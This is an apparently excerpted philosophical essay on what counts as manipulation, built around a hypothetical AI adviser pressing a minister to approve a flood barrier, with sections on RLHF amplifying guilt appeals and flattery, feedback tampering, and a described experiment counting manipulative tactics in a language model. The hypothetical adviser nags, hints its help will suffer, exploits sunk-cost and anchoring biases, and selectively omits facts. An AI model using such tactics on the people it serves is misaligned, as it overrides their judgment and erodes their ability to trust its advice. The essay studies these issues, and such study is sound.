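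The rule about emotions is harder to apply because nobody knows whether an AI system has emotions to share. If it has none, then on a strict reading it may not appeal to any emotion, so it couldn't show the minister a photograph of the last flood. On a looser reading, it may appeal to emotions that it judges appropriate, but that is close to Noggle's view again. (Deciding which emotions fit the facts is a separate problem.) On either reading, an adviser that feels no fear shouldn't tell her that it is afraid the river will flood.

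### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who wants a patient to take a drug the patient needs. The doctor makes clear he will be upset if the patient refuses. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best course, but he is intimidated, and he agrees because he thinks it will help him get on better with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult.

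This patient may have no false beliefs. The doctor really would be upset, and a good relationship with one's doctor is worth having. But the doctor added a drawback to refusing. This suggests treating the middle ground between persuasion and coercion as a scale of pressure. Joel Feinberg proposed a roughly similar "spectrum of force", which runs from outright compulsion down to simple requests.

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver add that whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's aims. They say it becomes manipulative when his main purpose is to engineer the other person's agreement by deliberately exploiting what he believes are weaknesses in her motivation, rather than to convince her in good faith that the action fits her own assessment of the outcomes.

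An AI adviser could exert this kind of pressure more persistently than a doctor. A human nagger gets tired and uses up goodwill he may need later. The AI could mention the barrier forty times a day, in the margins of a memo on hospital waiting lists or at the end of a reply about train times. If the minister took ten seconds to dismiss each mention, she would spend about thirteen hours doing so over four months. The irritation would probably bother her more than the lost time, and she could stop the mentions by signing.

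Whether persistent advice is manipulative depends partly on what the adviser repeats. The Stanford entry describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has the right to decide for herself and has said she doesn't want to hear them. This is excessive, but it doesn't seem manipulative. An adviser that returned every day with a new and relevant finding about the river would be more like this person than like a nagging child. But if it kept returning months after it had run out of findings, it could only be trying to wear the decision-maker down.

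The adviser could also hint that its help will suffer. When the minister turns down the barrier again, it replies, "Of course. I only hope this won't make it harder for us to work together on Thursday's questions." It hasn't threatened anything, and if she asked, it would deny that it meant anything. But she relies on it to get through parliament, so she is in much the same position as the patient. A doctor's displeasure is at least likely to be real. If the adviser isn't displeased and would work just as hard on Thursday, the hint is a trick as well as a form of pressure. But suppose that without a barrier the adviser would have to spend its time on evacuation plans, and her briefings would be thinner. Telling her so would inform her of a consequence that the adviser isn't imposing.

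Most of these writers say only that *some* manipulation is pressure, so Iago is no counterexample to them. A better test is whether pressure short of coercion is always manipulative. Suppose the government's chief engineer tells the minister he will resign if she cancels the barrier, because he won't put his name to a decision he thinks will kill people. He knows his resignation would hurt her. Few people would call him manipulative, and many would admire him. A simple scale of pressure would count the engineer as manipulative, but Kligman and Culver can probably avoid that result, since he isn't threatening to resign *in order* to get her signature.

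### Deception or a weakness

In one of the earliest philosophical papers on manipulation, Joel Rudinow first proposed that a manipulator uses deception or pressure, or plays on a supposed weakness of the target. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore has only two parts, deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

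One of his examples, which Barnhill quotes, concerns a man called Jones who is leaving for his weekly poker game when his wife appears in a see-through nightie and starts nibbling his ear. Jones accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying home, and she cheerfully admits it. Both of them know what she is doing, so there's no deception, but she is playing on a desire he finds hard to resist.

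The clause about weakness helps with the engineer, because a minister who minds losing her best engineer isn't showing any weakness. But it requires a definition of weakness. Barnhill suggests that a weakness is a trait that makes someone likely to fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in a way that typically isn't in her interest. Gullibility and vanity are examples. She adds that a manipulator can turn a harmless trait into a weakness by changing the circumstances. For example, a member of Congress gives a speech full of unfamiliar programs and acronyms, then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and says that the economy will tank if the bill passes. Looking for a simple pattern in a mass of information is normally sensible, but the speech makes listeners so desperate for one that they accept the pattern on her chart.

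An adviser that controls how much a minister reads could do this easily. It might send her six hundred pages at eleven at night, followed by one clear paragraph recommending the barrier. If she is conscientious, she will try to read every page and be even more tired when she reaches that paragraph.

Several other philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Such definitions cover more cases than trickery or pressure alone, but the Stanford entry objects that they don't explain what the two have in common. The two may have nothing in common, and English may use one word for two different things. The entry would accept this conclusion only after an honest search for a better one.

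Patricia Greenspan says that manipulation has elements of both coercion and deception but doesn't fit squarely into either. The adviser's false hint about Thursday fits her description well. But the entry argues that manipulation can involve one element without the other. Teenagers can pressure a friend to smoke without misleading him, and a pickpocket's accomplice can misdirect a tourist without pressuring him.

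### A mistake, or a family resemblance

Noggle, who developed the trickery account, has since tried to bring pressure into it. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* he claims that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts *akratically*, that is, against her own better judgment, as when someone eats a third slice of cake though she thinks she shouldn't. An akratic choice is a mistake, and so is a false belief or an unwarranted fear. His 2025 book builds the "Mistake Account" on this idea, defining manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake.

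Nagging fits the account fairly well. Suppose the minister still thinks the hospitals need the money more. She knows that stopping the adviser's messages isn't a good enough reason to spend several billion, but she signs anyway. The adviser has induced weakness of will. Michael Cholbi makes a related suggestion about *ego depletion*, the idea that resisting temptation uses up a person's self-control. On his view, a target whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect her considered values.

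Shlomo Cohen, who published his own book on manipulation in 2025, doubts that pressure works through akrasia. The case of the physician's patient shows one possible reason for doubt. The patient may judge that keeping his doctor's goodwill is worth taking a drug he feels lukewarm about, and he may be right. If so, he acted on his better judgment, and the doctor manipulated him without inducing a mistake. Noggle would have to say either that the patient did act akratically or that the doctor's pressure wasn't manipulation. Neither answer is absurd, but the second excludes a case that the pressure account was designed to explain. De Marco and Davies's *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* announced a 2026 issue in which Cohen and Noggle set out their views and respond to each other.

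Others have looked to the manipulator for what trickery and pressure have in common. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of influencing others too much. The opposite vice is influencing them too little, as when someone fails to stop a drunk friend from driving home. Her account fits the tireless adviser, but coercion and unwelcome argument are also excesses of influence. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, says the fault is the manipulator's indifference to whether his method reveals reasons to the target.

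Perhaps the different forms of manipulation have no common element. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" is connected with many features, such as deceptiveness, shrewdness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill jokes that she will fall back on this view when her readers produce seventeen counterexamples to her definition.

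Cohen has the most developed version. He thinks manipulation is a *cluster concept*, so an influence counts as manipulation to the extent that it resembles the clearest examples. The metaphor of operating a person as though she were a machine holds the cluster together. The metaphor is more apt if the influencer intends to work on her in this way, gets into her head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities and conceals what he is doing. It also matters whether the effects are unwelcome to her and whether the influence is out of place in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees, so no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence.

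*Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* also questions the contrast with rational persuasion, arguing that argument and other kinds of influence are deeply entangled and often two aspects of the same thing. For instance, a clear memo may convince a minister both because its argument is sound and because clear prose inspires confidence, and she couldn't say how much each contributed. This seems true, and it counts against any test that requires an adviser to use only reasons. A minister's office would still have to decide how much machine-like handling is too much. Barnhill's more recent advice may help. It is that, for many practical purposes, people don't need to agree on a definition, but should identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable.

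### Using a bias to reach a true conclusion

Suppose the government has already spent forty million on surveys for the barrier. That money is gone whatever the minister decides, so it's no reason to build. The adviser knows this, and it also knows that she, like many people, hates to abandon anything she has paid for, a bias called the sunk-cost fallacy. It reminds her how much the surveys cost, and she signs to avoid wasting the money. The figure is accurate, and the city does need the barrier.

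Most of the definitions count this as manipulation, but for different reasons. On Noggle's 1996 view, the adviser tried to make the minister attend to something that it considered irrelevant. Mills would say that it passed off a bad reason as a good one. It broke Dowding's rule about reasons. It also meets Barnhill's extra condition, since spending more to make up for money already lost doesn't typically serve anyone's interests. On the Mistake Account, the minister made a mistake in her reasoning, even though she made the right decision. On Rudinow's view, the adviser played on a weakness by using a bias it knew she had. The adviser's conclusion was true, but that doesn't change the result on any of these accounts.

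The pressure account doesn't apply to the case, because the adviser attached no penalty to refusing. The adviser may still have been manipulative, since pressure is only one way to manipulate. The case is a bigger problem for Greenspan's hybrid account. There was something misleading in the reminder but no pressure, so if manipulation requires both trickery and pressure, this wasn't manipulation.

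Klenk raises an objection to the trickery verdict. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level wants the pupils to eat salad. He doesn't want them to choose for bad reasons, and at most he accepts this as a side effect. The adviser could similarly say that it wanted a flood barrier and didn't want the minister to reason badly. But it mentioned the surveys *because* it expected her to reason badly about them. If she had reasoned well, the remark would have achieved nothing. The adviser got its barrier through her mistake, so the mistake is hard to dismiss as a side effect.

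Another of Klenk's cases is closer to the minister's. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden, and there is ample evidence in Biden's favor, but Bart trusts only sources that support Trump. Bart also loves donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and firmly believes that anyone associated with them should be in office, so Kelly appeals to that belief. Klenk thinks this has to count as manipulation on the trickery account, but he isn't sure that it is manipulation. His doubt is understandable, because Bart ends up with a true belief that he couldn't have reached from the evidence available to him. The minister, however, can read the hydrology report, so an adviser that appeals to her bias when it could have explained the report again can't claim, as Kelly could, that the evidence was out of reach.

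An adviser can also use a bias to correct another error. Suppose the minister underestimates the danger of floods, as people tend to do with dangers they can't easily picture. The adviser shows her one photograph of the last flood, which raises her concern to the level the adviser thinks the evidence supports. For Noggle this is counselling, since it moved her towards the ideal. For Rudinow it may still be manipulation, because the adviser used her tendency to respond to pictures more than to numbers. Noggle's verdict seems better here, because if using any known bias were manipulative, an adviser that understood the minister's mind well enough could hardly choose an illustration without manipulating her.

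His account is less helpful when the same act improves one thing and damages another. People's estimates tend to drift towards whatever number they have just heard, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Suppose the minister thinks the yearly risk is one in a thousand when it is really one in a hundred. Instead of telling her the correct figure, the adviser mentions a town abroad where the risk is one in ten, knowing that this has no bearing on her city, and then asks for her estimate. She revises it to one in a hundred. Her belief is now true, but she reached it by attending to something irrelevant, and Noggle gives no rule for weighing a better belief against worse attention. On the Mistake Account, this is more clearly manipulation, because the influence worked through an error. Cohen could place the case some way along his continuum, further than the photograph,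 because the adviser exploited a vulnerability and concealed it.

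## Manipulation without intent, and how researchers measure it

In the anchoring case, the adviser named the town abroad because it knew the number would shift the minister's estimate. An AI system might write the same sentence without knowing or wanting anything. That might not be manipulation under Noggle's definition, which, as Werner notes, covers only acts by which an agent *intentionally* influences someone's attitudes. A minister who discovered that such a system had been influencing her through her guilt for months would have to conclude, oddly, that nobody had manipulated her.

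### Intent, recklessness and the people behind the system

Human manipulators don't always know what they are doing. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but the presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to do so. Marcia Baron also thinks that people can manipulate without being aware of any intent to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) summarises her view as requiring only that a person intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about how. On this view, an official who is desperate for the barrier and says whatever seems likely to work, without caring whether it's fair, would be manipulating people.

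Neither idea fully applies to a machine. Joan plausibly has an unconscious motive, but a language model may have no motives at all. Recklessness normally means disregarding a known risk, which a system that knows nothing can't do.

Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2024), in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, use a hypothetical case to argue that calling a machine manipulative isn't just a loose way of talking about whoever built it. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that users will find interesting, judging interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views videos urging insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are appalled, but both groups keep watching. The engineer didn't foresee this, so it's hard to say that he was manipulating anyone, but at least the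 appalled viewers do seem to have been manipulated.

The engineer might still be at fault for carelessness. If a company trained the minister's adviser on approval ratings, knew that this could teach it to flatter, and never checked, that would be reckless in something like Baron's sense. Pepp and colleagues themselves think that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing such systems. But the company's carelessness bears mainly on who is responsible for the adviser's messages, and doesn't settle whether they manipulated the minister. Suppose two companies sell advisers that send her identical guilt-inducing messages, and only one company took every precaution available. It would be strange if one adviser had manipulated her and the other hadn't.

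### Influence that is there because it works

If we drop intent from the definition of manipulation and count any influence that bypasses or subverts someone's reasoning, the definition covers far too much. Pepp and colleagues imagine Daniel, who is three months sober and has recently left a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex, and he is overwhelmed by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without going through his judgment, but hasn't manipulated him.

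They solve this by counting a feature or behaviour as manipulative only if it is present partly because it tends to bypass people's reasoning. The effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the stranger has that face. The algorithm, by contrast, shows the insurrection videos partly *because* such videos keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to.

The condition works fairly well for the minister's adviser. Suppose a memo about the barrier contains a phrase the minister's late mother used to say, and reading it leaves the minister tearful and inclined to sign. The adviser hasn't manipulated her if the phrase is a coincidence. But it has if it writes such phrases because tearful readers tended to agree with it during training, even though it never thought about her mother.

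Klenk's indifference view also replaces intention with function. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that aims at a particular goal through means whose use isn't explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. Here, an influence can aim at a goal just by having that function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever any individual designer intended. A video site's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people watching, and nothing in it checks whether a video gives anyone a reason to watch. Klenk used to call the fault "carelessness", but the word suggested that manipulators are lazy, and many plan meticulously. Iago, for example, plans carefully but doesn't care whether Othello has good reason for what he comes to believe.

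The view is attractive for AI systems because it faults a system for what it lacks, so nobody has to find malicious intent in the system. But it has at least two problems, both of which Klenk acknowledges in some form. One is that it may count too much as manipulation. If developers trained a system only to produce text that people rate highly, the purpose of revealing reasons explains none of its output, and by this standard even a fair summary of the hydrology report is manipulative. The interview suit from the first section seems to count as manipulation too, since the applicant wears it because it works. A developer could reply that the ratings rewarded accuracy and clear evidence, so revealing reasons was part of what shaped the summary. That seems right for some systems, but outsiders would need to know a lot about the training to tell which.

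The other is that "revealing reasons" needs a definition and a test. Klenk suggests comparing the method used with the one somebody would choose in order to reveal reasons. This gives sensible results for the fair summary, which such a person would have written in much the same way, and for the reminder about forty million already spent on surveys, which they would have left out. It gives the wrong result for a politician who offers voters sound arguments purely because those arguments win votes. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating them, but an honest politician would have used the same arguments, so the test doesn't classify hers as manipulation.

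Another approach is to ask about the person being influenced. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. He asks readers to imagine *Othello* with a cyborg as Iago. Othello's beliefs would be just as flawed, so manipulation can't depend on the villain's inner life. If a bad dream had convinced Othello that Desdemona was unfaithful, his behaviour would be tragic but not manipulated. And if she really had been unfaithful, he could still complain about how he came to believe it.

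It is hard to say what counts as an injustice. Klenk considers two possible counterexamples, flirtation and experiments whose subjects have agreed to be manipulated, and replies that the injustice needn't be large. Injustice may be easier to identify in an official adviser's case than in a flirt's, because a government can write down what the adviser owes the minister.

### How training can select a tactic that nobody chose

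If what matters is why a tactic is there, we need to know how it could get there without anyone choosing it. A common way of training language models, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to write by predicting human text. The text includes novels and arguments as well as encyclopedias, so the model can already produce guilt trips and flattery.
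2. The model writes replies to many requests, and people rate the replies or pick the ones they prefer.
3. The developers use those judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people will approve of a reply.
4. They adjust the first model to make replies with high predicted approval more likely, and repeat.

These steps don't distinguish a reply that people liked because it was right from one they liked because it flattered them. Carroll and colleagues mention a suggestion that language models may often sound authoritative when they are wrong because raters were fooled by confident wording.

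A small difference in approval can make a rare form of manipulation common. Suppose that 1% of an adviser's replies contain an undeserved appeal to guilt, and that officials approve 55% of those replies but only 50% of the rest. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of reply more common in proportion to its approval rate. The odds that a reply contains an appeal to guilt then grow by 10% every round. After 50 rounds, slightly more than half of all replies contain one, and after 100 rounds, over 99% do. Real training adjusts a vast number of values inside a model and is much less tidy than this, but it also tends to amplify whatever scores well.

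The behaviour that training amplifies depends on what the developers measure. If they train on approval, the adviser may learn to tell the reluctant minister that her caution is wise, which won't help get the flood barrier built. If they train on changed minds, for example by rewarding the adviser whenever the minister's stated support rises from 30 to 70 out of 100, it earns the same reward whether she understood the flood risk or felt ashamed. This reward doesn't necessarily favour manipulation. If talking about hydrology moves ministers more than shaming them does, the adviser will learn to talk about hydrology, though it would then be much like the politician who argues soundly because it wins votes.

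Carroll and colleagues say the incentive is stronger when a system has power over the person and a long time horizon. A system that can't change anyone gains nothing by trying. A recommender system can't addict a user with one video, but it may be able to over time with many. Similarly, an adviser whose reward depends on a decision months away could use that time to influence the minister. Carroll and colleagues add that a company might produce the same effect without reinforcement learning, by repeatedly retraining and tuning its system and keeping the versions that earn the most.

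The argument is mostly about incentives, and a system with too little data or ability may not act on them. The paper's closest thing to field evidence is that social media companies have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait. This is consistent with recommender systems having learned to promote such posts, though the posts may also have spread for other reasons.

### Turning the philosophy into definitions

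Researchers who want to find such tactics need a definition that doesn't depend on knowing what a system intends. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, combines philosophers' rival accounts of manipulation as alternatives within one definition. A system's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and if that response is caused by bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure from the system.

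The definition doesn't mention intent. Its requirement that the system benefit partly replaces intent, because it separates systematic manipulation from error. "Benefit" means doing better on the system's objective, for example by earning more reward. An adviser that misreads a table and frightens the minister has made a mistake if the fright earns it nothing, but it has manipulated the minister if frightened people give higher ratings. This test is harder to apply once training has stopped, because the minister's signature may never earn the adviser anything. Perhaps "benefit" should then include getting the kinds of response that training used to reward.

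Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is broad and could include a story that plays on the emotions, or a joke that works by briefly misleading the listener. They would rather flag too many cases than too few. That is sensible when screening a system before release, but a minister who wants to accuse her adviser of manipulation needs a narrower definition.

They single out two dangers: feedback tampering, in which a system manipulates people into rating it more favourably, and a system persuading someone to give it more freedom, such as access to the internet. To counter feedback tampering, they suggest having a separate person evaluate the conversation, because someone who has been manipulated by a reply is less likely to mark it down. This helps only if the evaluator can resist the manipulation.

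Carroll and colleagues offer no single definition. They set out four features that a definition might use, and explain what is difficult about each.

The first is *incentive*, which exists if a behaviour would increase the system's reward in training. Researchers can draw a causal diagram with arrows from the system's actions, through the parts of the world they affect, to its reward. If one path runs through the minister's feelings, the system has an incentive to influence them. But people may disagree about how to draw the diagram, and having an incentive doesn't mean the system acts on it.

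Under a definition that doesn't require consciousness, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts. If the minister stops responding to guilt and the adviser switches to flattery, something in it seems to be pursuing her signature. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would count a system as a manipulator even if it had tried a harmful tactic only once, at random.

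*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her whether she is aware is unreliable, since she may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt her to say yes. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, and that someone who notices an influence without agreeing to it is being coerced. An adviser that nags counts against both claims, because the person notices the nagging and doesn't agree to it, yet it seems to be manipulation rather than coercion.

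*Harm* requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. For the minister, one possible baseline is the decision she would have made without an adviser. She would probably have refused the barrier, and it's controversial whether moving her away from that refusal harmed or helped her. A more cautious policy is to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, but a tutoring program would then count as manipulative for changing what its pupils believe about algebra.

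In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, Google DeepMind researchers El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) later proposed definitions that apply to a system's outputs. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Researchers can apply these definitions to a transcript without establishing whether the system had any intent.

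They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about his body. Similarly, a flood memo could give the correct risk in one sentence and imply in the next that only a coward would ignore it. The memo would fit both definitions. A reviewer could mark the two sentences separately, but if the minister signs, nobody can easily tell which one persuaded her.

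### An experiment with 10,101 people

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, based an experiment on this work and tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. They recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India through crowd-working platforms for nine studies. Each person considered a question about public policy, finance or health.

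Participants first recorded a view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favored one side. The others discussed the question for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

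Afterwards participants recorded their view again and had chances to act on it. In the policy studies they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, $3 in the US, to a campaigning group. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the health studies they chose between two food supplements and could give up bonus money for a trial. Participants learned at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

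The researchers measured manipulation in two ways. *Propensity* is how often the model used any of eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making someone doubt her surroundings
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model looked for these tactics in the transcripts. The researchers counted tactics only in policy conversations, because they had checked this model against human judgments only for those conversations, using 499 replies. *Efficacy* is how often people changed their views or acted, compared with those who had read the cards.

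The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. The lower figure is perhaps more worrying for a minister's office, since somebody could easily give an AI adviser a goal without thinking to forbid tactics such as guilt trips.

The extra tactics didn't reliably change more minds. In the policy studies, both versions of the model did better than the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting petitions signed, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. In finance, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them or getting people to stake money. In health, the manipulative version reversed more views than the version without manipulative instructions, which was worse than the cards at strengthening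 views.

In the one domain where the researchers counted tactics, using them about three and a half times as often made no detectable difference to the results, though a real difference may have been too small to detect. The study compares one model under two sets of instructions, so it can't show whether more manipulative models are generally more persuasive.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned others or made the person it was talking to doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The model may also have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting it, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

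Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result from one country or subject may not hold in another. This seems a good reason not to assume that any of these results hold for cabinet ministers.

### What the count would miss in a minister's adviser

A minister might be better protected than these participants in some ways, since she has civil servants to consult. But she would talk to her AI adviser for years, and it could learn what persuades her. The experiment involved short conversations with no shared history, and Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalized techniques for future work.

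The list of tactics also doesn't include flattery, anchoring or the omission of information. An adviser that buried the cheaper alternatives after nine hundred pages of tidal data might use none of the eight tactics. In other cases, the count could include fair persuasion. Whether it's fair to remind the minister of the last flood depends on whether she cut the maintenance budget, and a judge that sees only the transcript may lack that information.

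Efficacy has a different limitation. It records that someone changed her mind but not why, which Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge by calling it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative". Suppose the adviser mentions the forty million already spent on surveys, and the minister signs. The figure is true and the remark contains none of the eight tactics, so the adviser scores zero for propensity and one success for efficacy. An adviser that persuaded her by explaining the hydrology report until she understood it would get the same scores.

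## Misleading or wronging someone with true evidence and sound argument

So far, explaining the hydrology report has been the innocent option in the flood-barrier case. Calling it innocent relies on an old assumption that reasons leave people free to make up their own minds. Cholbi (2016) notes that some of John Stuart Mill's remarks rule out compelling people for their own good but allow reasoning with, persuading and entreating them.

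Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, test this assumption with a definition narrow enough that their cases are hard to dismiss as something else. One person, A, rationally persuades another, B, to adopt an attitude if:

- A brings it about that B adopts it.
- A does so only by giving B reasons for it.
- B adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons.
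- A intends all of this.

A reason here is a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, and A has to state it explicitly. Threats and bribes don't qualify.

Mitchell and Douglas then list five features that can make an influence wrong. It may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, harm her, or come from someone whose place it isn't to influence her in that way. Each makes the influence a *pro tanto wrong*, which means there is a moral reason against it that stronger reasons can outweigh. They say an influence can meet all four conditions for rational persuasion and still have several of these features.

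### True statements and a false conclusion

In the simplest case, Daphne has just walked past a shop and seen that it is unexpectedly closed. For her own reasons, she wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, that today is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has spoken to mentioned a closure. All of this is true and is evidence that the shop is open, so Charles concludes that it is.

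An adviser designed to favour large construction projects could treat the minister the same way. Suppose a new survey shows that the city stands on much higher ground than anyone had thought. The adviser reminds her that the old embankment failed, that the sea is rising and that two similar cities have built barriers, but does not mention the survey.

One could object that Daphne didn't persuade Charles *only* by giving him reasons. She also withheld the one fact that mattered, and her reasons would have failed if he had known it. If her silence was part of her method, this wasn't rational persuasion, and rational persuasion may still be innocent. Noggle's trickery account supports the objection because it counts Daphne as a manipulator for trying to give Charles a belief she knew was false.

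The problem with this defence is that nobody states every relevant fact. If any omission disqualifies a persuader, almost no persuasion is rational. If only some omissions do, we need to know which ones, and that is an ethical question that the word "rational" was supposed to have settled. The label also makes little practical difference to a minister's office, because an official who checked the adviser's memo line by line would find nothing to correct.

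The capability gap makes this kind of deception easier. Mitchell and Douglas describe a climate change denier who collects real but weak evidence from across the internet and publishes it. A climate scientist could see how heavily other evidence outweighs it, but most readers couldn't. An AI adviser could probably assemble an equally respectable file for nearly any conclusion about a river, and a minister who isn't a hydrologist would be in the position of those readers. (Overwhelming her with the sheer number of claims is a further problem.)

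### Telling each audience a different part

Claudia Mills describes a politician who talks about jobs in a conservative, working-class neighbourhood and doesn't mention his support for gay rights. He saves that for a gay and lesbian lobbying group, where he doesn't mention that he wants to cut government-sponsored AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because no politician can discuss every policy at every event, and it makes sense to cover what each audience cares about most.

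Mitchell and Douglas reply that he avoids gay rights because the subject would cost him votes, not because the audience doesn't care about it. The conservative voters may care about gay rights as much as about jobs. They may also assume that he would have raised anything important to them, and so form a false picture of him. In a separate article, Mitchell argues that choosing who sees which arguments can be morally problematic even if the communicator uses only rational persuasion.

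Suppose the same AI system advises the whole cabinet. It tells the finance minister that a barrier would cost less than another flood, but not that a planned wetland will add a third to the cost. It tells the environment minister about the wetland, but not that the barrier will block a fish migration. Both have heard true and relevant reasons, and they would discover what was missing only by comparing notes. This seems worse than what Mills's politician does, because voters know that he is campaigning, whereas the ministers think they share an adviser.

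Mitchell and Douglas believe that the internet makes such selection easier because algorithms can match messages to the people most likely to respond. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, blames the environment. A minister's private exchange with her adviser is not a toxic platform, but it also lacks the other people who might have brought up the fish in a cabinet meeting.

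### Leaving out a fact because she would misread it

Daphne wanted Charles to believe something false. The minister's usual adviser, however, believes on good evidence that the city needs the barrier, so what it leaves out may bring the minister closer to the truth.

Suppose dredging has lowered the river's average level over the past ten years. The decline is irrelevant to the flood risk, because the floods come from storm surges at sea. The adviser expects the minister, who would rather fund hospitals, to take the decline as proof that the risk is shrinking, so it never mentions the decline.

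Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation". Applied to the minister, his five conditions are:

1. The adviser aims to persuade her that the city needs the barrier.
2. It holds this to be true and rationally justifiable.
3. It knows a true fact that it suspects she might take as important evidence to the contrary.
4. It deliberately doesn't mention the fact, out of concern that it could mislead her.
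5. She has no compelling reason to expect the adviser to leave out such things.

The last condition excuses a good deal of one-sided argument. People expect salespeople and politicians to present only their own side, and nobody expects a science teacher to raise every conspiracy theory. The condition would also excuse an adviser that openly advocates for flood defences. Problems arise when the minister and her adviser understand the adviser's role differently. Breakey gives the example of a doctor who recommends a treatment and thinks it natural to discuss only the medical science, while the patient expects to hear anything the doctor thinks she would find relevant.

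Whether this is manipulation depends on the account. It may not be by Noggle's 1996 standard, because the adviser sincerely thinks the river's average level is irrelevant. But it seems to meet Alan Strudler's condition, since the omission works only because the minister is unaware of it.

Breakey thinks the adviser wrongs the minister in three ways. She hasn't consented to having evidence left out, since she presumably wants to decide on all the evidence she would consider relevant. It disrespects her as a thinker, because the adviser has assumed she would reason badly and done the reasoning for her. And it interferes with how she runs her own life, which includes deciding what to learn about and from whom. This last complaint is weaker for a minister acting in office, since the barrier isn't her private affair, but the decision is still hers and the adviser wasn't appointed to make it.

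The minister may also come to regret a belief she acquired in this way. Breakey points out that such a belief is vulnerable if the missing evidence turns up. If she announces the barrier, a member of the opposition might read out in parliament ten years of falling river levels, which she has never seen and can't explain. She may well conclude that the adviser deceived her, and stop trusting it about the storm surges too.

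One reply is that she is responsible for her own beliefs and could have looked up the river levels. Breakey answers that people don't know what information they are missing. Persuaders usually present themselves as thorough and frank because this makes them more convincing, so their listeners have no reason to check. We also don't excuse lying on the grounds that the victim could have looked up the truth.

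The philosopher Stephen John offers a more serious challenge, arguing that experts' duties to the public ultimately rest on what serves the public's interest in having true beliefs. Most people have an idealised picture of science, in which researchers never exclude data or hold to a theory dogmatically. When the "climategate" controversy exposed some ordinary scientific practices, people who held this picture came to doubt global warming. John concludes that scientists sometimes have ethical reason to hide how their work is done. By similar reasoning, the adviser should say nothing about the river's average level.

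Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as tools for producing good results. He adds that the expert may be wrong, and that people who plan to manage other people's beliefs tend to overrate their own judgment. He allows that in rare, urgent and very serious cases the consequences might justify rational manipulation.

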